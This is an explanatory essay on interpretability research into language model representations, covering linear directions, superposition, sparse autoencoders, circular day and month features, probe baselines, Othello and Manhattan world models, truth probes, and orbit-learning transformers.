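Here γ(y) is the unembedding vector of the token y, λ(x) is the last activation for the text x, A is an invertible matrix, and γ₀ is a vector subtracted from every unembedding vector, which doesn't affect the probabilities. Park and colleagues choose A so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. This gives a way of measuring lengths and angles called the causal inner product.

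According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, this construction gives concept directions a clear causal interpretation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, are more sceptical. When activations change coordinates by a matrix A, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to keep giving the same readings. No fixed rule converts one into the other in all coordinates, so the match between them depends on the choice of inner product. Yao and colleagues cite a well-known experiment on how models refuse requests. The researchers added a vector to activations at its full length and, separately, used only its direction to remove a component. Both interventions worked, and the researchers reported them as evidence for a single refusal direction, although the vector's length matters only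 in the first.

The right angles are also weaker evidence than they look. Two random directions in a space with d dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions that is 0.016, or about 89 degrees. The vectors for gender and English-to-French translation are nearly perpendicular, but the vectors for two random lists of words probably would be too. Lee and colleagues cite experiments that found this, and others in which the change of coordinates itself pushed random vectors towards right angles.

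The theory also does not cover most of its uses. The derivation assumes that scores are dot products of activations with unembedding vectors, which is true only after the last layer. Researchers mostly use probes and steering in the middle layers, where these methods tend to work better. In one 28-layer model, both were most effective at layer 15 for traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness. Nobody has a good explanation for why the middle of the network should be more linear than the end, the only place where the theory predicts linearity.

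### More features than dimensions

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model that can write about many subjects presumably needs more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular.

Four made-up features in three dimensions show how this works: French (1, 1, 1), sport (1, −1, −1), question (−1, 1, −1) and computer code (−1, −1, 1). The angle between any two is about 109 degrees. The activation is the sum of the vectors for the features present, and the reading for each feature is the dot product of its vector with the activation, divided by 3.

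| Features present | Activation | French | Sport | Question | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| French, sport | (2, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| French, sport, question | (1, 1, −1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −1 |
| All four | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rule that counts a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5 is correct whenever one or two features are present. With three, the readings are too weak to pass the threshold. With all four, the vectors cancel and the activation is the same as for a text with none of them. Superposition therefore depends on few features being present at once, which seems a fair assumption about most text.

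Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how far this can go. Let m be the number of features, k the largest number present at once, and d the number of dimensions. If each feature that is present disturbs a reading by less than ε/k, then k of them disturb it by less than ε. Among m random directions, even the worst overlap is only about √(log m / d), up to a constant. Setting that equal to ε/k gives

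d ≈ k² log m / ε²

So going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the number of dimensions required, while going from 10 features active at once to 20 quadruples it. Garg and colleagues also proved that no other arrangement does much better if the read-out is linear. With a non-linear read-out, roughly k log(m/k) dimensions would be enough. Their result shows that an enormous number of linear features would fit, but not that models store them this way. It also shows that, contrary to a common picture of superposition, the vectors that store two features don't have to be nearly perpendicular to each other. The probe for each feature only has to be nearly perpendicular to the vector that stores the other.

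Another problem with a plain sum of concept vectors is that it loses word order. If "actor" is (3, 1) and "chef" is (1, 2), the sum is (4, 3) whether the actor sees the chef or the chef sees the actor. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models multiply each word's vector by a vector for its role before adding the results. With (1, 0) for subject and (0, 1) for object, the sum is a table with the subject's numbers in the first column and the object's in the second, so swapping actor and chef swaps the columns. They tested this on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. Sums built this way accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in three language models' activations at the full stop. Linear probes can still read such activations, but "chef" has one direction as a subject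 and another as an object.

Representing categories as directions raises a different problem, because a direction for "eagle" and a direction for "bird" don't show that every eagle is a bird. Xiong treats a category as a region instead. The bird region contains all the points that lie far enough along the directions for having feathers, laying eggs and flying. Points in the eagle region must also lie far enough along the direction for hunting, so the eagle region is inside the bird region. Xiong reports that embeddings in language models fit this scheme for hierarchies of animals, plants and food, though another language model, GPT-4o, supplied the lists of attributes.

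### Why country–capital is linear and company–CEO isn't

Even among relations between pairs of names, some are much more linear than others. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the reason in the training text. For each relation, they approximated everything the model does between a subject and its answer with a single formula:

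o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the activation at the subject ("Miles Davis") in a middle layer, and o is the final activation from which the model predicts the answer ("trumpet"). The matrix W and the vector b are estimated from eight examples and then used for the whole relation. This is a looser standard than king − man + woman, which only allows adding a fixed vector, because W can also rotate and stretch s. The formula was tested by using it to edit s so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "guitar", and counting how often it did.

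How well this worked depended mostly on how often subject and answer appeared together in the training text (a correlation of 0.82). In OLMo-7B, a model whose training data is public, the edits worked more than 90 per cent of the time once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and about 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. How early in training a relation reached the threshold made no difference. Lee and colleagues illustrate the pattern with country–capital, which is linear, and company–CEO, which isn't.

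Stars and their constellations did worst of all the relations that Merullo and colleagues highlight. A star and its constellation appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average, and the edits worked 44 per cent of the time. Yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time, so it evidently stores these facts in a form that the formula doesn't capture.

The connection also works in reverse, so a second program could use how linear a relation is to estimate how often a name occurred in the training text. Its estimates were within a factor of ten about 70 per cent of the time. It estimated 59 occurrences for Caroline Bright, the name of Will Smith's mother, when the true figure was 48, but its estimate for the constellation Boötes was off by a factor of 346.

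Frequency can't be the whole explanation, and a correlation doesn't show that it is the cause. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, approached the question with mathematics, using a very simple network that learns about red and blue squares and circles. One can measure the direction for shape on the red items (red square minus red circle) or on the blue ones. If shape has a single direction, the cosine between the two, α, is 1. After long training it settles at

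α = (1 − √(ν₁ν₂)) / (1 + √(ν₁ν₂))

where ν₁ measures how much the effect of shape depends on colour in the inputs, relative to the effect it has regardless of colour, and ν₂ measures the same for the outputs the network has to produce. If both are 0.25, α is 0.6. If either is zero, α is 1. A concept therefore gets a clean direction when it works the same way in every context, on at least one side of the network. A lower α has a practical cost, because a probe trained on red items then makes more mistakes on blue ones. Yang and colleagues also proved, for two common non-linear functions, that the alignment is worse after the function than before it. In Gemma 4, a recent Google model, removing the function made probes generalise better.

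### Circles and spirals

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. A line from Monday to Sunday would put those two neighbouring days as far apart as possible.

On a circle, adding days becomes a rotation. Number the days from Monday = 0 and put day n at

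(cos(n × 360°/7), sin(n × 360°/7))

Counting from Monday as day 0, Saturday is day 5, so it sits at an angle of 257 degrees, at the point (−0.22, −0.97). Adding two days means turning this point by 103 degrees. Turning a point (x, y) by an angle φ takes it to (x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ), which here gives (1, 0), at 360 degrees, the point for Monday. The rotation therefore needs no special rule for the end of the week.

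To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues asked them to complete sentences like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On similar questions about months, they got 125 and 143 out of 144. The researchers then moved the activation's point on the circle to a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the circle carries the day that the model uses to answer.

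It is less clear whether the model then rotates anything. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues (2026) in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but doesn't compute with it. According to the title of that work, Llama does these sums by base-10 addition.

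Gupta and colleagues also question whether points on the circle between the days mean anything. An earlier result suggested that they do, because "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gupta and colleagues found that clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and that phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as much. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's guess at the hour a train leaves by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't place the activation between the two days either. It stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the centre of the circle.

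The model seems to have seven separate states for the days of the week that happen to form a ring. The week is an easy case for this conclusion, though, because there are no days between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues leave colours, which do have intermediate shades, for later work.

According to Lee and colleagues, researchers have found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent numbers as a spiral when adding two-digit numbers, and that Llama 3 70B represents the periodic table as another spiral. A spiral combines a circle with a line. If one turn covers ten numbers, then 7, 17 and 27 lie above one another, so the angle gives the last digit and the height gives the rough size. Chemical elements have a similar pattern, because atomic number keeps increasing while some properties repeat.

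These shapes refute the strong version of the hypothesis if a direction has to be a single line. This objection is limited, because a circle lies in a flat plane and two weighted sums of an activation's values give the position on it. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in this sense, and propose that an activation is a sum of features that may each need several dimensions.

### Shapes that come from counting words

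It would be natural to suppose that a model learns the circle of months because it needs to calculate with dates. But word counts alone were enough for Karkada and colleagues to predict it, and the details of their derivation explain other shapes too. If the PMI of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, then each row of the table of months is the row above it moved along by one place. The standard way to break such a table into simpler parts gives waves that go round the year once, twice, three times and so on. With θ as the month's angle on the calendar (30 degrees per month), its vector comes out as

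(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …)

The first two entries describe a circle. In real text, the PMI falls off roughly exponentially as the gap between months grows. That makes a₁ the largest amplitude, so the circle is the main shape and the faster waves add ripples to it. The same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples for years of history, which don't wrap around, and slow waves across the map for the American states. Together with the earlier result about king and queen, this suggests that yes-or-no attributes produce straight steps and attributes that vary gradually produce curves.

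When Karkada and colleagues deleted every count of two months occurring together, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words like "ski" and "beach" also have seasons, and how often each month occurs near them is enough to place it in the year. The words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, couldn't restore the circle. The proofs apply to word vectors. For large language models, the evidence is that the predicted shapes match the observed ones. A program that only counts neighbouring words ends up with the same circle, so finding one in a language model is weak evidence of how the model computes.

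### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

A probe can find only the features that somebody thought to look for and label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, and it learns its dictionary of vectors at the same time as it learns to rewrite activations with them. For an activation x, training minimises

‖x − D · ReLU(Ex)‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in ReLU(Ex))

The matrix E turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The matrix D turns the list into a copy of the activation, and the columns of D are the dictionary. The squared term measures how much the copy differs from the original. The last term adds λ for every dictionary vector used. In practice, researchers replace this count with a smoother penalty, because a count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient for training.

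In the four-feature example, a French text about sport has the activation (2, 0, 0). A dictionary of the four feature vectors rebuilds this exactly using two of them, with a penalty of 2λ. For a French text with none of the other features, it needs only one vector, while a dictionary of the three coordinate axes needs three. If most texts have only one of the features, the four-vector dictionary has the lower total penalty, so training should find it.

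The best-known product of this method is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models, and found a dictionary vector for the bridge. Lee and colleagues recount that turning it up steered the model's writing towards the bridge. The label therefore passed a fairly demanding test, because the researchers could use it to predict the effect of their intervention. Other vectors in the dictionary concerned security holes in computer code, flattery and deception.

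It doesn't follow that the model itself works with a unit called "Golden Gate Bridge". Suppose that French and sport often occur together. A larger dictionary can then lower the loss by λ on each such text by adding a fifth vector, (2, 0, 0), for French sport. This changes the list of the model's "features" without changing the model. In practice, autoencoders of different sizes split the same model's concepts differently, and the loss function gives no reason to prefer one division to another as the model's own.

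The same incentive affects how the autoencoder represents the circle of weekdays. It is penalized twice as much for describing a point on the circle with two dictionary vectors as with one, so it tends to learn many vectors, each for a different part of the circle. Engels and colleagues recovered the circles only by grouping dictionary vectors that point in similar directions. They then ranked the 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by how hard each was to break into simpler features, and weekdays came 9th and months 28th. Good scores on the usual overall measures often don't show whether a feature reflects something the model has learned.

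### Back to single neurons

Individual neurons are an obvious alternative. A neuron is one entry of the widened vector in a feed-forward layer, with its own key and value. Neurons are more plausible candidates than most directions for the model's own units, because the function that sets negative entries to zero acts on each neuron separately. Rotating the coordinates of the widened vector would therefore change what the model computes.

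Anthropic (2023) rejected neurons as units of analysis because many respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for instance, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition was a proposed explanation for these mixtures, and sparse autoencoders were meant to separate them.

Recent work is more favourable to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and used the neurons to trace which parts of a model cause a given behaviour.

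Even if every neuron had a single clear function, superposition would remain. The 16-layer model in which graduate students found a pattern for every key has 65,536 feed-forward neurons, all of which write to a residual stream with 1,024 entries. Their value vectors can't all be perpendicular, so a direction in the stream can still mix the outputs of many neurons that are each interpretable alone.

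## Do the numbers describe the world or only the text?

Suppose a story mentions a locked door, somebody then unlocks it, and a probe can read "unlocked" off the model's activations at "door". The model may be tracking the state of the door, or its activations may only record that "unlock" appeared near "door". In a lecture, *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) described an attempt to distinguish these possibilities using instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids. Linear probes on small models from around 2019 gave the correct contents of about 75 per cent of the beakers, but assuming that no beaker ever changes gets 63 per cent. Andreas also asked whether the probe was reading a representation of the world or just a collection of statements about each object, and thought it was probably the collection, together with everything those statements imply.

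The implications of the text matter, though. If the only instruction is to pour the red liquid into the green and stir, the resulting colour isn't in the text.

### What a probe has to beat

A model computes its activations from text, so they can't contain more information than the text does. The list of moves in a board game determines the position on the board, and a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the position from any activations that preserve the list. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not whether the model or the probe computed the position, or whether the model uses it.

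In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check whether a probe reads information from a model's activations or learns the task itself. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "cat" might be number 17 in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word.

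A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control. A non-linear probe scored 97.3 and 92.8. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores selectivity, and it was 26 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the non-linear one. The non-linear probe's 97.3 per cent is weak evidence about ELMo, because it did nearly as well on meaningless labels.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. If it did, the probe should learn random labels equally well from any activations. Hewitt and Liang's figures suggest otherwise, since their linear probe's control score was 71.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer but only 65.2 per cent on its second. Words are presumably easier to identify from the first layer, so their labels are easier to memorise. A control score is still a useful warning,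 but it doesn't measure the probe alone.

Random labels also can't reveal that simple clues in the text give the answer away. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe with a floor, the score of a program that sees only surface features of the input, such as the letter sequences in a name. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the result is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

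share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 0.6 and the ceiling is 1, a probe that scores 0.8 is halfway between them. If the floor is 0.8, the same probe does no better than the floor.

Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention such as steering. A failed attempt to remove information is harder to interpret. According to the title of *Refit the Probe* (2026), deleting a single direction doesn't test whether the information is necessary. The information may survive in other directions, where a newly trained probe could find it.

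### A board game learned from lists of moves

The best-known experiment that meets all these requirements uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move has to trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so knowing who placed it isn't enough to know whose it is now.

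In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of squares and was not given the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain the low error rate, because a model trained without any of the games that open on square C5, a quarter of all possible games, still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time.

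Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent they got wrong on an untrained network. Non-linear probes got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that a non-linear probe may have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the network. Non-linear probes got about 26 per cent wrong on the untrained network, which partly answers this worry.

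Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels and trained linear probes to tell "mine" from "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Accuracy rose from between 62 and 75 per cent to 99 per cent, according to Lee and colleagues. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that such probes correctly labelled 90.8 per cent of squares after just the first layer. They point out that these labels suit the task because the legal moves depend only on whose discs are whose.

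A little algebra shows why the labels make such a difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then m × t, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only compute something of the form am + bt + c:

| | Black to move (t = 1) | White to move (t = −1) |
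|---|---|---|
| My disc (m = 1) | black: a + b + c | white: a − b + c |
| Your disc (m = −1) | white: −a + b + c | black: −a − b + c |

The two readings for black discs add up to 2c, and so do the two for white discs, so both black readings can't be above a threshold while both white readings are below it. A linear probe therefore fails on colour even if it can read m and t perfectly. The early failure came from probing for colour, and the model had represented the board in a simple form all along.

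Garg's baseline for Othello is a program that records who placed each disc but never flips any. When discs are labelled black or white, it gets 80 per cent of squares right. The linear probe gets only 74 per cent, so its result is no evidence that the model represents the board. When discs are labelled "mine" or "yours", the baseline gets 81 per cent, and the linear probe closes 92 per cent of the gap between that and a perfect score. That improvement can only come from information about flips.

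Li and colleagues adjusted the model's activations in small steps until the non-linear probe classified a chosen square as the other colour. They then compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of moves wrongly included or left out from 2.68 to 0.12 per position. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The result on unreachable boards is the strongest of the series, because the model can't have memorised which moves follow from a position that never occurs. Nanda and colleagues later changed the model's moves in a similar way just by adding vectors to its activations.

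Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy and found similar board features across the models.

It is less clear how far this result extends. The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the Othello work as support for the view that language models build world models, and connected this to a qualified claim about understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the model acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves, but argues that calling this a world model doesn't establish any further ability, such as learning new distinctions the way a child does. Othello is also an unusually favorable case because its move lists are complete and never wrong, unlike text on the internet.

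### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for something similar in models trained on ordinary text. They ran the names of places through Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and collected the activations at the last token of each name. They then looked for the matrix W that best turns these activations into latitude and longitude:

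minimise ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A is the activation for one place, and the matching row of Y holds that place's true coordinates. The second term penalises large entries in W, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places. For dates, Y holds years, such as the years books were released. Lee and colleagues report that both kinds of probe improved up to about the middle layers and then levelled off.

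Gurnee and Tegmark used three sets of places: the whole world, the United States and New York City. According to *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024), they also compared the linear probes with non-linear ones and tested them on whole blocks of places left out of training. The second check is important because a probe could otherwise do well by learning roughly where each country is and putting every town in the middle of it.

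The spelling of a place name gives some clue to its location, since a name that looks Polish probably belongs to a place in Poland. Garg trained a program on only the sequences of two to four characters in each name. Its R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it accounted for, was 0.61 for the world and 0.46 for the United States. The Llama probes still closed 63 to 77 per cent of the gap between these scores and a perfect score of 1. For New York, the spelling program scored 0.33, while the probes scored 0.22 on the smallest model and 0.36 on the largest. Names there often contain a borough or a street number, so these scores are no evidence of a street-level map.

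Another objection is that text alone contains information about where places are. Nearby places appear in the same news reports and travel guides, and counting which words occur together is enough to produce a rough map, as Karkada and colleagues' derivation for the American states suggests. Garg's floor can't test this objection because it uses only the letters of the name, not word counts from a large body of text. Such counts could account for all of the score above the floor.

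The force of this objection depends on the claim. Towns appear together in text partly because they are near each other, so a map made from word counts still describes the world, though indirectly. The objection does count against the stronger claim that the model has worked out a geography that goes beyond those counts. Probe scores also don't show whether Llama uses the coordinates when it answers a question about distance or gives directions.

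### Events that could not happen

Word counts are less useful for telling an unlikely event from an impossible one, because people rarely write about either. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) used sentences about such events to examine what models represent beyond the probability of a text. For example, a sentence might say that someone chilled a drink with ice (commonplace), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (nonsensical).

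The sentences came from *Shades of Zero*, in which Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) found that people can tell impossible events from nonsensical ones even though they rate both as having almost no chance of happening. The researchers also estimated that the sentences in the four categories are about equally frequent in ordinary text.

For each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues subtracted the activation at the full stop of one sentence from that at the full stop of its counterpart, and averaged the differences over many pairs. To classify two new sentences, they computed the dot product of each one's activation with this average vector and compared the results. They tested the vectors on sentences from other studies, where events were impossible for different reasons, so a vector built from physical impossibilities, such as baking a cake in a freezer, also had to classify biological ones.

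In models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors classified sentences at least as accurately as sentence probability did, and sometimes much more accurately. They distinguished even improbable from impossible events with roughly 85 per cent accuracy, according to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*, an account of the study published for its presentation at an April 2026 conference. The vectors also worked on sentences designed to mislead. The words in "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" belong together, while those in "funded by the traveler" don't, and this caused systematic errors in classification by probability.

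The two-billion threshold may reflect how people trained models in different years as much as it reflects size, since six of the 11 models were below it and four of those were versions of GPT-2 from 2019. The order in which the distinctions appeared is more persuasive, because it was the same across model sizes, layers and the training of one model. The models first separated nonsense from everything else, and last separated the improbable from the impossible, a distinction that young children also struggle with.

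Lepori and colleagues then used three of the vectors to predict how many people would call an event possible. These are some of the results for Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters:

| Someone is about to… | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
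| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The vectors have a slight advantage in this comparison because they supply three numbers per sentence, compared with one for probability. But other sets of three directions, including random ones, also did worse than the vectors.

The interventions are the weakest part, and Lepori and colleagues call them preliminary. They added the vectors to the activations of two models while the models completed 30 sentence openings. After "Someone measured the furniture using a", one model normally continued with "tape measure". With the vector for impossible events, it produced "telescope" and "microscope". With the vector for nonsense, its suggestions included "word". But after "Someone hit the ball with a", the nonsense vector led to "hammer", "bat" and "club". Across the openings, the completions became less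 probable in the expected order. But a vector that merely disrupts the model would also make its text less probable, and Lepori and colleagues compared the results only with those from adding no vector.

The study's lead author, Michael Lepori, described the result as some evidence that models encode "something like the causal constraints of the real world". That seems fair if one stresses "some". The vectors track a distinction that sentence probability does not capture, and they track it for several kinds of impossibility. But a model may make this distinction without anything like physics, by learning which combinations of things and actions writers treat as normal. That would also rule out cleaning a cloud.

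### True and false statements

If activations separate possible from impossible events, they might also separate true statements from false ones. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that activations do this along a linear direction. A probe trained on one set of statements, for example about which country a city is in, also worked on others. By changing the activations, Marks and Tegmark could also make a model treat false statements as true and true statements as false.

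Levinstein and Herrmann had already pointed out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that earlier probes of this kind could learn any property that coincided with truth in their training examples, such as being widely believed or resembling sentences in an encyclopaedia. The probes they tested did badly even when a statement was simply negated with "not".

Suppose a probe is trained only on sentences that say a city is in some country. Each sentence is true exactly when the city and country match, so the probe can get every answer right just by detecting matches. In "Paris is not in France", the pair still matches but the sentence is false. A probe trained on both plain and negated sentences can't rely on matches alone, because a match makes a plain sentence true and a negated one false.

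Garg's retest is evidence that the direction captures more than the wording of sentences. The retest used a baseline that relied only on character and word sequences. Trained on plain and negated sentences about cities and tested on negated sentences about Spanish words, this baseline was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Marks and Tegmark's probes were right 96 to 99 per cent of the time.

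Testing a probe on the kind of sentence it was trained on can be much less informative. For statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the floor reached 97 to 99 per cent without any activations, because a statement that starts with "ninety" and gives that number as the larger one is usually true. But probes trained on these statements also scored 97 per cent on Spanish translations, where the floor was 49 per cent, so they had evidently learned something more general than the wording of numbers.

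This deals with negation and surface wording, but not with the rest of Levinstein and Herrmann's objection. Nearly everyone who writes about Paris puts it in France, so a direction for "true" and a direction for "what most texts agree on" would give the same readings for statements like that one. To tell the two apart, researchers need statements that are true but widely denied, or false but widely repeated. Intervening on the direction doesn't distinguish them, because a model might well use a direction for general agreement when it judges whether a statement is true.

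### Good predictions from a bad map

In all this work, researchers choose a property and look for it in the activations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, instead tested whether a model's outputs were consistent with a coherent map. They trained transformers on journeys between Manhattan intersections, each written as a start, a destination and a list of moves such as north or east. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes under varying traffic, and some from random wandering.

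By the usual standards, the models did very well. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and the model trained on shortest routes produced the shortest possible route 97 per cent of the time. A linear probe could also identify the current intersection.

Vafa and colleagues added a test they call compression, which checks whether the model treats the same continuations as legal after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's moves with random legal ones.

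| Trained on | Legal next turn | Intersection found by probe | Compression score | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest routes, varying traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map implied by the routes of the model trained on random walks. It contained streets pointing in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's, so occasional mistakes on top of a good map don't explain the impossible streets.

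A model can be right about nearly every turn and still have a map like that. The paper proves that a model with perfect next-turn predictions would have the right map, but nearly perfect predictions don't guarantee a nearly perfect map, which the paper illustrates with a version of the game Connect 4.

In one game, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. If one board has 3 discs in the first column and another has 300, the same seven moves are legal on both, and the legal moves differ only after 700 more discs have been dropped into that column on each board. A test that checks only the next move will almost never detect the difference between the boards.

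Manhattan has the same problem on a smaller scale. Two intersections that both allow a turn north or east can't be told apart by the next turn alone, so a model that confuses them makes no visible mistake until later. Shortest routes also cover only a small part of the routes a driver could take, so a model trained on them can rely on patterns that hold as long as nothing unusual happens. Those patterns fail on random routes, and the model trained on random routes was by far the best at detours. Even so, about a quarter of its routes became invalid when three-quarters of its moves were random.

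The results in the table show that probing for a model's position is not enough to tell whether it has learned how the streets connect. In both models trained on shortest routes, the probe found the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time, yet nearly all of their routes became invalid with 10 per cent detours.

Othello models sometimes do better on these tests. When two openings led to the same board, the model that Li and colleagues trained on tournament games usually failed to treat them alike. The model trained on random games passed, and it continued to play legally after detours. Nanda and colleagues used this second model too, so the best internal evidence and the best behavioural evidence come from the same model.

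A representation can serve one task well and still be little use for another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each possible Othello board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained models further on a few examples. They then checked whether different move lists leading to the same board got the same answer. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with no earlier training scored 0.71. Models tended to treat different boards with the same legal moves as if they were the same. When a model of another design, Mamba, had to produce the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged, so it had recovered enough of the board for the task it was trained on. These results don't contradict the interventions, which show only that the board representation controls predictions of legal moves.

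In the same study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law behind its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. For one sample of solar systems, the program returned cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Each of five samples gave a different formula. When a simpler model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

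Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure was partly due to the experiment's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins are neighbours. It learned this only roughly (R² = 0.86), and it couldn't compute a force that depends on distance without accurate distances.

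Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The model now predicted orbits well but still didn't learn Newtonian mechanics. When it was given 100 past positions, its activations encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). This is Johannes Kepler's approach, which describes the shape of an orbit without explaining it. When the model was given only two past positions, it encoded the force better than the ellipse, and linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999.

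The reason is easy to see from the usual approximation for a small time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

To predict a planet's next position from only the last two, a network also needs the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, so it has to work out something equivalent to the force. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and predict the next position along it. This method gave more accurate predictions because it was less sensitive to noise. Training rewards accurate prediction, so it favoured Kepler's method of describing orbits as ellipses.

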